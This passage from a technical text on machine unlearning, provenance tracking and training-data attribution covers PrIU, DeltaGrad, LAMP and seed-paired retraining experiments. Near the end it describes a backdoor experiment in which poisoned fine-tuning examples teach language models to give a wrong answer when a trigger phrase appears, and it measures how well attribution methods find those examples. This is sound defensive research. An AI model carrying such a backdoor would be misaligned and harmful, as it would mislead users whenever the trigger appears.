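PrIU-opt, a faster version for data with few features, makes further approximations. For linear regression, it treats each step as if it had used the whole data set, so it needs to store only one table. It splits this table once into independent directions, calculates how a deletion changes the strength of each, and then computes the result of all the steps along each direction using ordinary numbers instead of matrices. This assumes that the deletion barely changes the directions themselves. For logistic regression, PrIU-opt stops recording new lines after about 70% of the steps, because by then the lines hardly change.

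### Speed, accuracy and memory

Wu and colleagues tested both versions on six data sets. They corrupted some rows by rescaling them, trained a model on the data with those rows included, and then deleted the corrupted rows, which made up between 0.01% and 20% of the data. They compared how long the update took with how long it took to retrain using the same batches without those rows.

For linear regression on SGEMM, a data set of running times for graphics-processor programs, PrIU-opt was up to two orders of magnitude faster than retraining. For logistic regression, the largest speedup was about 23 times, on the forest data set Covtype with batches of 10,000 rows. With batches of 200 rows, the speedup on the same data was only about 6 times. Large feature sets reduced the speedup further. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, PrIU was about 2.6 times faster than retraining when 0.1% of the rows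 were deleted.

The smallest gain was 10%, on the news articles in RCV1. That data set is sparse (nearly all its entries are zero), and ordinary retraining can skip the zeros. The compressed tables would have few zeros, so for sparse data PrIU uses only the straight-line approximation and stores no sums.

These times leave out the time spent collecting the provenance, which happens during the original training run. Collection time matters little to an analyst who will test many deletions, but it could turn the speed-up into a slowdown for someone who makes only one. If collection took as long as one full training run, a 2.6-fold speed-up would make up for it after two deletions, and a 10% speed-up only after eleven. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues removed ten different subsets from enlarged copies of three data sets, again without counting collection time. The speed-ups were about tenfold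 for HIGGS (simulated particle collisions), 4.6-fold for Covtype and 3.2-fold for Heartbeat (heart recordings).

Storing the sums also takes memory. The last two columns show the memory each version used as a multiple of what retraining used.

| Data set | Rows | Features | Batch size | Steps | PrIU | PrIU-opt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGEMM | 241,600 | 18 | 200 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SGEMM with random features added | 241,600 | 1,518 | 200 | 2,000 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
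| Covtype, small batches | 581,012 | 54 | 200 | 10,000 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Covtype, large batches | 581,012 | 54 | 10,000 | 500 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Covtype, large batches, more steps | 581,012 | 54 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 15.7 | 13.0 |
| HIGGS | 11,000,000 | 28 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Heartbeat | 87,553 | 188 | 500 | 5,000 | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| RCV1 | 23,149 | 47,236 | 500 | 3,000 | 1.1 | not run |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 500 | 1,000 | 33.7 | not run |

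The method is least attractive on CIFAR-10, where the speed-up was modest and the memory overhead was largest. CIFAR-10 is also the data set closest to practical uses of neural networks.

In every test, the updated model's accuracy on held-out data matched that of the retrained model, even with 20% of the rows deleted. Matching accuracy is weaker evidence that the models are similar than matching weights would be. On Covtype, both models scored 48.76%, which is also the share of rows with the most common forest type (283,301 of 581,012), so two quite different models could match by always guessing that type. Wu and colleagues also compared the weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. PrIU-opt scored at least 0.979 on every logistic regression. On HIGGS, 2 of the 58 weights changed sign,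 though both changes were small.

The same tests included influence functions, which use the trained model to estimate the effect of removing data, without repeating any training steps. Earlier work had used them to remove a single row, and Wu and colleagues extended them to many rows. The extended version was up to ten times faster than PrIU-opt, but far less accurate when 20% of the rows were deleted.

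| Data set | Accuracy, retraining and PrIU-opt | Accuracy, influence function | Similarity to retrained weights, PrIU-opt | Similarity, influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covtype, small batches | 48.76% | 36.93% | 0.992 | 0.624 |
| Covtype, large batches | 48.76% | 37.99% | 1.0 | 0.738 |
| Covtype, large batches, more steps | 48.76% | 46.38% | 1.0 | 0.471 |
| HIGGS | 52.99% | 47.99% | 0.979 | −0.040 |
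| Heartbeat | 82.78% | 74.34% | 1.00 | 0.143 |

This is a hard test for influence functions, which assume that a deletion changes the model only slightly. The test removed a fifth of the data, the rows that Wu and colleagues had deliberately distorted. The results show that adding up single-row estimates is risky for large deletions, but they provide little evidence about how well influence functions handle the deletion of one ordinary row.

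### Exact updates without gradient descent

For some models, we can remove a row's influence without repeating any training steps. The best weight for the three-row regression is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squares, 15/6 or 2.5. Removing the third row subtracts 12 from the first sum and 4 from the second, which changes the weight to 3/2, or 1.5. The prediction at 2 therefore falls from 5 to 3.

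Both answers are exact, but they describe a different model from the earlier one, whose prediction fell from 3.2 to 1.08. Two gradient steps leave the weight well short of its best value, so explaining a prediction from the two-step model requires the second pair of numbers.

Schelter (2020), in *Amnesia*, calls this kind of change a decremental update and requires it to satisfy

forget(learn(*D*), *d*) = learn(*D* without *d*)

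where *D* is the whole data set and *d* is one person's data. He gives procedures for four kinds of model:

- A ridge regression, which is linear regression with regularization, keeps a factorized version of the table of feature products and the sum of features times answers. The update adjusts both and solves for the new weights.
- A naive Bayes classifier keeps counts of how often each feature value occurs in each class. The update subtracts the person's values from the counts.
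- A nearest-neighbour classifier that sorts examples into buckets of similar ones only has to remove the person's example from its buckets.
- A recommender that suggests items people often choose together keeps a count for each pair of items. The update lowers the counts for pairs in the person's history and recalculates the similarities that used them.

Schelter tested naive Bayes and nearest neighbours on three data sets each, and updating the model was always more than 1,000 times faster than retraining it. For ridge regression, updating was 10 to 100 times faster on two small data sets and more than 1,000 times faster on one with 463,715 rows, because the update time depends on the number of features, not rows. The recommender's speedup depended on how active users were. It was about 100 times for film ratings, with an average of 143 per user, and 1,000 to 100,000 times for two data sets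 with averages of 20 and 34. The timings left out reading the training data, which only retraining requires, so the full speedup would be larger.

Schelter also shows why deleting the raw records is not enough for a bank or a bookshop. In a public data set of book ratings, one user had read four novels about teenage suicide. Deleting that user's records would not change the recommender's existing table of similarities between users. In that table, three other users had similarities to the deleted user of about 0.2 or more, compared with an average of about 0.04. Their reading lists contained three of the four novels, so anyone with the table could make a good guess at the deleted history.

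Schelter attributes the speed of these updates to sparse dependencies, meaning that each person's data affects only a small part of the model. This is true of the buckets and the item pairs, but in ridge regression one row can change every weight. Ridge regression is fast to update because the row enters through sums of fixed size. Gradient descent generally has neither advantage. Schelter excludes it because each version of the weights depends on all the rows used so far and on all the previous versions. PrIU can handle gradient descent for regression because the sums for each step do not depend on the weights, or depend on them only through the choice of lines.

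### Why deep networks fall outside the guarantees

A deep neural network passes its input through several layers of weights, with a non-linear function between layers. Without the non-linear functions, the squared error would still depend on the data only through sums of fixed size, so the stored sums would work even with several layers. With them, a row's effect on the weights depends on how strongly it activates each unit of the network, which in turn depends on the current weights. Binary logistic regression has only one curve per row to replace with a line, whereas a network has one per unit for each row, and an inaccurate line in an early layer changes the inputs to all the later ones.

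PrIU's proofs that the error in the weights stays small also fail for deep networks. With regularization, linear and logistic regression are strongly convex, so their loss forms a bowl with a single lowest point. Each training step then multiplies the existing error by at most 1 − ηλ, a number below 1, and adds a small new error, so the total stays small. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and an error that grew by 1% a step would be about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps.

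*DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020), which shares two authors with PrIU and appeared the same year, is a more general method. It stores the weights and the full gradient at each step instead of sums. After a deletion, it corrects each stored gradient for the change in the weights, using an estimate of the curvature (how fast the gradient changes as the weights move). Every few steps it recalculates the full gradient to keep the estimate accurate.

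In the three-row regression, the average gradient at a weight of 1.0 is −6 and the curvature is 4. The average gradient at 0.3 is therefore −6 − 4 × 0.7 = −8.8, and the sum over the three rows is −26.4. Subtracting the third row's gradient at 0.3, which is −21.6, leaves −4.8, or an average of −2.4 for the two remaining rows. Subtracting 0.1 times that average from 0.3 gives 0.54, the correct answer. The correction is exact here because squared error has the same curvature everywhere, but for most models it is approximate.

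DeltaGrad ran 1.6 to 6.5 times faster than retraining on four logistic regressions. Its largest speedup was on RCV1, where PrIU gained only 10%, though the two experiments used different hardware and very different batch sizes. DeltaGrad's error bounds require strong convexity. A modified version for neural networks uses the shortcut only where the training loss appears locally convex and calculates full gradients elsewhere. It was tested on a network with one hidden layer of 300 units, trained on images of handwritten digits. It ran about 1.4 times faster than retraining and produced weights close to the retrained ones, but there is no proof that it will always do so.

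A more common approach avoids tracing most of the network. Many organizations take a large pretrained model, freeze it, and train only a small final layer, or head, on their own data. If the head is a ridge regression, it depends on that data only through two sums. Quan, Wu and Montana (2026), in *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models*, use this when several institutions or users train a shared head without pooling their raw data. Each sends only its sums to a server, which adds or subtracts them and solves for the new head. On four image and text data sets, the result matched retraining to within one part in a billion. The order of additions and deletions makes no difference in exact arithmetic. Repeatedly adjusting a stored solution can build up rounding errors, so Quan and colleagues recommend recalculating it from the sums when it becomes unstable.

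A ridge head can only fit linear relationships between the frozen model's features and the answer. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by sorting similar inputs into bins and storing, for each bin, the number of examples and the sum of a simple base model's errors on them. A prediction adds the corrections from the relevant bins to the base model's output, and deleting an example means subtracting its contribution from its bins. The base model is trained on a small random sample of the data, so deleting an example in that sample forces a full rebuild. In the main tests, this was expected for 1 in 200 deletions.

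The system comes in two versions. In one, only the random sample determines the bins, so deleting any row outside the sample removes every trace of it. In the other, all the inputs help to determine the bins, and a deletion removes only the row's label, so the row stays in the model's lineage. Tavory and colleagues compared the label-only version with SISA, a method that splits the data into groups, trains a separate model on each and retrains only the affected group. The label-only version's accuracy was within 2 percentage points of SISA's on 11 of 15 data sets. On tasks with few classes, its expected deletion time was 4 to 483 times shorter than SISA's.

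For all models of this kind, the exact guarantee covers only what the organization trained on top of the frozen network. If a deleted photograph was also used to train the network itself, subtracting the photograph's sums from the head does not remove that earlier influence. Quan and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from their guarantee.

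## When nearly every output depends on nearly every input

PrIU's stored sums do not extend to deep networks, but the lineage labels from the fraud filter do. Security researchers call this labelling taint tracking and use it to follow untrusted data through a running program. In iterative training, the labels soon become uninformative because nearly every label reaches nearly every parameter.

### How labels spread

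Each training step starts from the old weights, so a weight keeps the labels it had and gains those of the new batch. Suppose a network trains on 50,000 images in batches of 500. Its weights carry 500 labels after the first step, 1,000 after the second and all 50,000 after 100 steps, which is one pass through the data. From then on, the lineage of every prediction is the whole data set.

That lineage is correct, but it gives no help in finding which of the 50,000 images caused an error.

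Splitting the training data among separate models limits the spread of labels to each model, but not to their combined predictions. In SISA, which *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced, the models exchange no information during training, so each of ten models would carry only a tenth of the labels. But a prediction combines the answers of all ten, so it carries every label.

*LAMP* (Ma, Aafer and colleagues, 2017) measured how labels spread in PageRank, an algorithm that ranks the nodes of a network, such as web pages or user accounts. Every node has a starting rank, and in each iteration it receives a share of the rank of every node that links to it, so labels travel one link further per iteration. The labels marked starting ranks rather than training examples, but repeated updates mix them in the same way. The table gives the results after ten iterations.

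| Graph | Nodes | Average labels per output | Most labels on one output | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StanfordWeb | 1,000 | 723 | 1,000 | 825% |
| GoogleWeb | 34,546 | 6,194 | 21,349 | 1,103% |
| TencentUser | 10,970 | 1,293 | 8,306 | 1,023% |
| TencentMsg | 83,306 | 12,342 | 82,194 | 1,345% |
| Twitter | 96,401 | 32,593 | 72,294 | 1,483% |

The average output depended on between 12% and 72% of the nodes, and the most dependent output depended on at least 62%. The extra running time comes largely from merging these large sets of nodes at every operation.

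Taint tracking can also make mistakes. *Neutaint* (2019) lists overtaint (labels on values that do not depend on the source) and undertaint (missing labels) among its known problems. But better tracking would not shorten the lists much here, because the dependencies are real, though mostly tiny. Standard PageRank multiplies the contribution of the starting ranks by a damping factor, usually 0.85, in every iteration. About 20% of that contribution is left after ten iterations and 0.03% after fifty. The ranks approach the same final values wherever they started, but they still carry the labels of the starting ranks.

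### Derivatives in place of labels

LAMP, the system that Ma and colleagues built, gives each input a number instead of a yes-or-no label. The number is a partial derivative: how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. LAMP works it out one operation at a time with the chain rule, which combines the derivatives of successive operations. One of the paper's examples has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂:

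*p* = 2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂

*q* = *x*₂²

*r* = *p* × *q*

If *x*₁ is 2 and *x*₂ is 3, then *p* is 13, *q* is 9 and *r* is 117. The derivatives of *p* with respect to *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 2 and 3, and those of *q* are 0 and 6. To get the derivative of a product, we multiply each factor's derivative by the other factor and add the results.

For *x*₁: 2 × 9 + 0 × 13 = 18

For *x*₂: 3 × 9 + 6 × 13 = 105

Taint tracking would put both labels on *r*. The derivatives add that *r* is about six times as sensitive to *x*₂ as to *x*₁.

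Computing a derivative for every input at every operation would slow down everyday use, so LAMP does this work in a separate process. The original program runs as usual and writes a short log of the branches it took and the values needed to differentiate products (here, *p* and *q*). LAMP also generates a second program from the original, and this second program uses the log to compute the derivatives on request.

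Branches need special treatment because a derivative cannot describe the jump in output that can occur when a program switches branches. Suppose the program takes one branch if *r* is above 100 and another otherwise, and each input may vary by 10%. Lowering *x*₁ by 0.2 lowers *r* by about 3.6, which keeps the program on the same branch, but lowering *x*₂ by 0.3 lowers *r* by about 31.5, which is enough to switch branches. In that case LAMP restores the logged state, runs the program down the other branch and reports the difference between the two outputs. Such reruns were rare, with two across all the test data at 10% variation and 20 at 40%.

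Ma and colleagues tested LAMP on 12 algorithms, including several versions of PageRank. Logging slowed the original programs by less than 1%. Computing the derivatives afterwards added 250% to the running time on average, while taint tracking added 1,133% and needed about twice as much extra memory. Between 87% and 96% of the derivatives were below one in a million, and fewer than 0.1% were above one in a thousand.

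To check the computed derivatives, they chose inputs with derivatives above 0.001, changed each by 10%, reran the program and compared the actual change in output with the predicted one. Over 500 trials per data set, the observed and computed derivatives differed by about 0.00001 or less on average. PageRank is an easy case for this test because each new rank is a weighted sum of old ones, so the derivatives stay the same however much the starting ranks change.

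### The Weibo ranking

Ma and colleagues used LAMP to investigate why PageRank had placed an unknown account with fewer than 200 followers among the top 50 on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Those followers had followers of their own, so a list of everything the rank depended on would have been long. The derivatives showed that the rank came almost entirely from one follower, who was also unpopular.

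In this weighted version of PageRank, the share of a follower's rank that passes through a link is the link's weight divided by the total weight of the follower's outgoing links. Many of this follower's links had negative weights, which made the total very small. If the weights were 10, −4 and −5, the total would be 1, and the account with the link weighted 10 would receive ten times the follower's rank instead of a fraction of it.

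The negative weights came from how other researchers had prepared the data. They had taken the number of times a follower reacted to an account's posts, multiplied it by a badly chosen constant, and subtracted the number of posts the follower ignored. After Ma and colleagues corrected the constant, the account fell to a rank that matched its popularity.

They also traced errors in a spam filter trained on 30,000 YouTube comments. It gave a harmless comment about a Michael Jackson video a spam score of 0.9997, and the derivatives showed that the word "videos" had contributed most. Ignoring very common words and raising the default score for unknown words increased the filter's accuracy from 60% to 99% on 5,665 comments. A person had to work out what was wrong with the word scores, and the trace did not identify the training comments behind them.

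Derivatives describe the effects of small changes, so they can be a poor guide to the effect of removing data. In the fraud filter, the threshold moves by 50 cents for every dollar on row B. At that rate, reducing B from 300 dollars to zero would lower the threshold by 150 dollars. It actually falls by 100, because row A becomes the largest ordinary amount once B drops below it. If the duplicate row B′ is present, the threshold has no single derivative with respect to B, because raising B raises the threshold but lowering B does nothing. *Fine Grained Dataflow Tracking with Proximal Gradients* (2019) handles such cases with a form of calculus for non-smooth functions. Its prototype was more accurate than three taint trackers, with less than 5% added overhead on average. A later section covers influence scores, which apply gradients to training examples in neural networks.

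### Finding enough inputs to reproduce an output

We can look for a few inputs that are enough to produce the same output, instead of weighting a long list. *Explaining Outputs in Modern Data Analytics* (Chothia, Liagouris and colleagues, 2016) adds this to differential dataflow, a system for iterative computations that recalculates only what has changed. Each operation keeps enough information to match its outputs to its inputs, and a trace follows these matches backwards.

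One of their tests finds groups of connected users in a social network. Every user starts with a number and, in each round, takes the smallest of their own number and their neighbours' numbers. Suppose Ann has the smallest number and Ben is her neighbour. Ben gets Ann's number in the first round, but the program recomputes his number from all his neighbours in every later round. A naive trace follows all those neighbours, then their neighbours, until it includes every link in the group.

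Chothia and colleagues shorten the trace with two rules. The trace includes only records that existed when the output first appeared, and when an operation picks the smallest value, it follows only that value. Ben's trace then contains just his link to Ann. On a LiveJournal network with 69 million links and a Twitter network with 1.5 billion, traces had three to five links and most took less than 10 milliseconds. With only the first rule, some contained as many as a million. Recording the information for these traces increased the running time by 84% to 188%.

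A naive trace can also leave out inputs that matter. Suppose one document is "the quick brown fox" and another is "the lazy dog", and for each document a program counts the words that appear in no other. The first document's count is 3, and all three words trace back to that document. But running the program on that document alone gives 4, because "the" no longer appears anywhere else. Chothia and colleagues rerun the computation on the traced inputs, look for new intermediate results that affect the output, and trace those back too. In this example, tracing "the" adds the second document. They repeat this until the traced inputs reproduce the output, which must happen eventually because the set can only grow towards the full data.

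One test paired users by their ranked preferences, so that no two users would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Explaining some pairs took as many as a hundred rounds of tracing. On the Twitter network, the explanations became so large that Chothia and colleagues left out users with more than 1,000 links.

These inputs are enough to produce the output but may not be necessary, like a witness in why-provenance. For example, Ann and Ben stay connected without their direct link if they have a mutual friend. In gradient descent, there may be no smaller set that is enough. The three-row regression reached a weight of 1.6 after two steps, and no single row or pair of rows gives that weight.

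### Recording only the prediction

We can also avoid the growth of labels during training by starting the record afterwards. *Provenance-Enabled Explainable AI* (Zhang, Zhou and Ujcich, 2024) records the steps from an input to a prediction in a graph that starts from the model's parameters and the input features. A trace can therefore show which details of a loan application affected a credit score, but not which past applications shaped the parameters.

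The PXAI system speeds up explanation methods that change one feature at a time and rerun the model, by recomputing only the results that lie on a path from the changed feature to the output. This was about 100,000 times faster for a document classifier in which most words had no connection to most topics. It saved almost no time for neural networks with 1,024 units per layer, because every feature feeds every unit. The dependencies therefore spread within a single prediction much as they do in training.

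Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the lost speed by removing the connections with the smallest contributions and derivatives. This made explanations up to four times faster, not counting the time spent finding connections to remove. In one credit-score example, removing half the connections left the three most influential features unchanged.

In one test, PXAI did record the training of a model, *k*-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns each data point to the nearest of several centres and moves each centre to the average of its points. Because deleting a point directly changes only the centre it belonged to, much of the recorded computation still holds. With 100 clusters, updating the record was 35 times faster than clustering again from scratch.

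PXAI keeps its graph in memory and does not use parallel processing, which makes it impractical for large language models. Two newer systems trace which parts of a prompt affect a language model's output, but neither traces training data. *GIF* (2026) measures how strongly each span of the prompt changes the output, instead of giving the whole prompt one label. *Sightline* (2026) uses the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, and removed about half of the unnecessary labels in a test with an AI agent. *Sightline* also includes a proof that low sensitivity cannot guarantee that an input has no effect, so discarding every low score may discard real dependencies.

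### Complete records of training runs

A record of training can include scores as well as lineage. *Traceprop*, for example, captures gradients and the source rows they came from in the same pass. A record that only shows which data was used, however detailed, does not measure how much that data affected a prediction.

Wang (2026), in *Training, learning and inference*, recorded 13 complete runs of nanoGPT, a compact program for training language models. Each entry lists a source, the operation applied to it, the particular occasion on which it was applied, the result and the source's role. The entries link to form a graph that connects the training data to every gradient, optimizer state and weight change.

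Wang took weight updates from one run, applied them to a model from another, and compared the results with skipping the updates. The same update had different effects on different models. The three-row regression, whose best weight is 2.5, illustrates this. Adding 0.6 to a weight of 1.0 lowers the average squared error by 2.88, but adding it to a weight of 2.5 raises the error by 0.72. An example that produces the same update early and late in training can therefore help the first time and do harm the second. Wang found the same dependence on the model's state in an image classifier and an image generator, with three runs of each.

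The effect of an update also depends on its size. Wang applied single updates at an eighth, a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of their full strength. Some effects grew almost in proportion to the strength, but others levelled off, accelerated, changed direction or changed sign. Linear and quadratic approximations made at the starting point did not reliably predict the effect of the full update. They may still be good enough for coarser predictions. In 91% of 5,088 cases from held-out runs, a quadratic approximation correctly predicted whether the model would get a test item right after an update.

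In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, Wang used a record to find which of 64 actions had led to an outcome. Tracing back from the outcome left nine candidates, and replaying the history showed that three of these had not affected the outcome. Training a model with credit assigned to the other six gave the same results as training it with the true answer.

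## Designing an experiment that removes data and retrains

To measure how much data affected a prediction, rather than record that it took part, we can retrain without it. Suppose the bank now uses a neural network as its fraud filter and suspects that a purchased file of past payments, in which some frauds carry the label "ordinary", makes the network miss frauds. It could test this in six steps:

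1. State the hypothesis and the expected direction, for example that removing the file will raise the scores of 200 frauds the filter missed.
2. Choose the unit to remove: a cell, a row, a group of rows or a whole source.
3. Choose the output to measure, such as a score or a loss.
4. Choose the alteration: delete, replace, reweight or edit.
5. Train several models on the original data and several on the altered data, keeping everything else the same.
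6. Compare the outputs, and compare the difference with the effect of removing the same number of random rows.

The bank should settle the first four steps before training anything. If it tested 100 groups of rows that had no effect, about five would still have estimated effects more than two standard errors from zero by chance.

### Choosing the unit

Removing a single row often has a smaller effect than chance does, even though a row is the natural unit for explaining one prediction. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) trained image classifiers on just 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs. They removed one image at a time and tested whether the loss on each test image changed by more than the noise in training. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the removal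 had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. When the starting weights varied between runs, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. When the starting weights were fixed and the batches were reshuffled, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487.

The true position is probably worse, because the test by Nguyen and colleagues compares 50 saved models trained with the image to 50 trained without it and treats all 2,500 pairings as independent measurements. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) reports an average correlation of only 0.04 between the leave-one-out effects from runs with different starting weights. Nguyen and colleagues did find some training images with consistent effects, but these were rare.

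Removing a group of examples combines many small effects and takes out duplicates that would otherwise make up for one another's absence. Results also tend to be more stable for large groups. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the contributions of whole domains of text changed in broadly the same way over training across seeds, except in one run where training went badly wrong.

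Removing larger units of data gives less specific answers. If the purchased file is also older than the bank's own data and comes from another country, removing it tests all these differences at once. Removing only the rows with suspect labels would test the hypothesis better. Removing a single cell is more specific still, but most models cannot accept a row with a missing value, so it requires choosing a replacement value.

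### Choosing the output

A classifier usually computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability.

A removal can appear helpful when measured by one of these outputs and harmful when measured by another. Suppose a fraudulent payment has a logit of 2.0 for "fraud" and 1.0 for "ordinary". After a removal, the logits are 2.5 and 2.2. The fraud logit has risen by 0.5, but the model is less sure that the payment is fraudulent because the margin has fallen from 1.0 to 0.3, which raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.55.

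Loss can also understate changes in confident predictions. Raising the correct class's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the loss by only 0.009, but with two classes it raises the margin by 2.3. The predicted class is even less sensitive than the loss, because it changes only when another class becomes the most probable.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, measured how much these choices matter. They began with a logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, a model simple enough for them to compute the effects exactly. They took one extra training step on each of 1,000 training examples in turn and ranked the examples by the resulting change in each output. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.747 between the loss and margin rankings, but only 0.408 between the loss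 and logit rankings. On a small neural network trained on photographs, the figures were 0.944 and 0.501.

The regression's rankings were computed exactly, so a better estimator would not have removed the disagreement. One alternative, a "soft" margin that takes all the other classes into account, gave exactly the same ranking as loss because it always rises when the loss falls. This match is guaranteed only for a single prediction, and averaging the output over several predictions can make the rankings differ.

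### Finding corrupted data with different outputs

Li and colleagues then used different outputs to search for bad training data. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on 45,000 photographs. In the main test, 20% of these had wrong labels. Three gradient-based estimators (explained in a later section) scored each photograph by its effect on 5,000 examples with verified labels. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all the mislabelled photographs rank above the rest and about 0.2 if the order is random.

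| Estimator | Loss | Logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| LiSSA | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

Using the logit instead of the loss improved TracIn's result by almost three quarters but made LiSSA's worse. The differences also appeared after retraining. Removing the 10% of photographs that TracIn ranked as most harmful raised test accuracy by 3.20 percentage points when TracIn used the logit and by 1.06 when it used the loss. TracIn also did best with the logit at every noise rate from 5% to 40% and on three other image networks.

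The language model experiment used Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 5,000 science questions, each with an explanation and an answer. Of these examples, 500 were given a wrong answer and another 500 were given an explanation from a different question. The four outputs were the loss over the whole response, the loss over the explanation alone, the logit of the answer, and the answer's margin over the other choices.

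The best output to use depended on the type of fault. For wrong answers, the answer logit and margin scored between 0.64 and 0.94, while explanation loss scored 0.11 to 0.13, which is close to random. For mismatched explanations, gradient similarity scored 0.596 with explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. The same reversal occurred in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Another test used a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. In 500 poisoned examples, a trigger phrase appeared in one kind of context with a wrong answer. Another 500 examples had the same phrase in a different context with the right answer. The table shows how well TracIn separated the poisoned examples from the rest. A random order would score about 0.1.

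| Model | Prompts on which the backdoor worked | Response loss | Explanation loss | Answer logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81% | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 0.246 | 0.104 | 0.855 | 0.826 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 0.115 | 0.101 | 0.464 | 0.363 |

The prompt and the target answer mattered as much as the type of output. On Qwen3-8B, TracIn scored 0.872 when it measured the logit of the wrong answer on prompts with the trigger, 0.061 when it measured the correct answer on the same prompts, and 0.308 when it measured the wrong answer on prompts without the trigger. The other three gradient-based methods scored at most 0.221 on this model, whichever of the four outputs they used.

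For the bank, this suggests measuring the fraud scores of the missed payments, because those scores could change a lot while the average loss over all payments stayed flat.

### Deleting, replacing, reweighting or editing

Deleting data also changes the amount of training. Suppose the bank trains on 50,000 payments in batches of 500 for ten passes, or 1,000 steps, and the purchased file holds 10,000 of the payments. Without the file, ten passes take 800 steps, so the model might do worse because it has trained less. Keeping 1,000 steps means 12.5 passes, so the model sees each remaining payment more often. Keeping the number of passes fixed shows what the bank's usual procedure would produce without the file, while keeping the number of steps fixed comes closer to isolating the effect of the file's content.

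Replacing the file with 10,000 other payments keeps both numbers the same. The result then depends on the replacements too, so a large improvement may mean that the new payments are unusually good. Repeating the experiment with several random sets of replacements would show how much the choice of replacements matters.

Editing data tests a narrower hypothesis than deleting it. Correcting the wrong labels in the purchased file keeps the payments and changes only what the model learns about them. If correction helps more than deletion, the payments are useful and the wrong labels caused the problem.

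Reweighting changes how much a row counts in the loss. Nguyen and colleagues removed images by setting their weights to zero, which keeps every image in its original place in the batch. This doesn't fully remove an image from a network that uses batch normalization, because the network rescales its internal values using averages over the whole batch, including the zero-weight images.

Slightly changing a training example's weight can give a different answer from removing it. In Li and colleagues' regression, agreement between the rankings from exact removal and from a tiny increase in weight was 0.980, but it fell to 0.771 as the increase grew. On their small neural network, agreement was close to zero. The direction of the effect matched for only 5% to 11% of examples, far fewer than expected by chance, so some shared factor probably affected both results. Possibly, the network had not finished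 training and both procedures trained it further.

Even plain deletion can mean several things. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, compared three ways of deleting text from the training of a small language model, Pythia 160M:

- Masking puts a dummy text with zero weight in the deleted text's place.
- Filtering takes the text out and leaves a smaller batch.
- Repacking fills the gaps with later texts, which changes every batch that follows.

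Masking, filtering and repacking all train on the same remaining texts, but they produced different weights in all four deletions tested. When the deleted texts came late in training, the distance between the weights from masking and filtering was 0.33, and between masking and repacking it was 1.95. When 20 texts were deleted from the start of training, both distances were about 3.2. These distances don't establish which deletion method is better.

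If the loss is an average, removing one of eight examples from a batch raises the weight of each of the others from 1/8 to 1/7, whereas a sum leaves their weights unchanged. In the three-row regression, lowering the divisor after a removal gave a different regression weight from keeping it fixed. Abdullah X uses a sum so that a deletion removes one contribution without rescaling the others.

### Training noise and paired seeds

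A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. It determines the starting weights, the order of the data and any random changes to the examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes pairs of short training runs that differed only by a slight change to one starting weight. The two models in a pair disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of predictions.

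One remedy is to train in pairs. Each pair has one run on the original data and one on the altered data, with the same seed and batch order. Subtracting one output from the other cancels whatever noise they share. If *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences and *n* is the number of pairs, the standard error of the average difference is *s*/√*n*. An effect of size *d* is therefore two standard errors from zero when

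*n* = (2*s*/*d*)²

If the paired differences in fraud score have a standard deviation of 0.05, the bank needs the following numbers of pairs:

| Average effect | Pairs for two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.005 | 400 |

These are minimums. With 25 pairs, an experiment would miss a true effect of 0.02 about half the time, because the measured average is as likely to fall below 0.02 as above it. With about 49, it would detect the effect four times out of five. Very small samples also need a stricter threshold, about 3.2 standard errors for four pairs. The bank can estimate *s* from a few trial pairs before deciding how many to run.

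Pairing can save a lot of training. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the bank compares unrelated runs, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.14. Detecting an effect of 0.02 at two standard errors then takes 200 runs of each kind, compared with 25 when runs are paired.

Fixing only one source of randomness may achieve little. In 64-pass runs from the same 2023 paper, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.160 percentage points when everything varied and 0.158 when only the starting weights varied. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports a similar overlap between sources of randomness for an image generator. Its quality score had a standard deviation of 0.438 when everything varied, 0.336 when only the noise added during training varied, 0.294 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.221 when only the data order varied. Rounding differences between processors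 contributed little.

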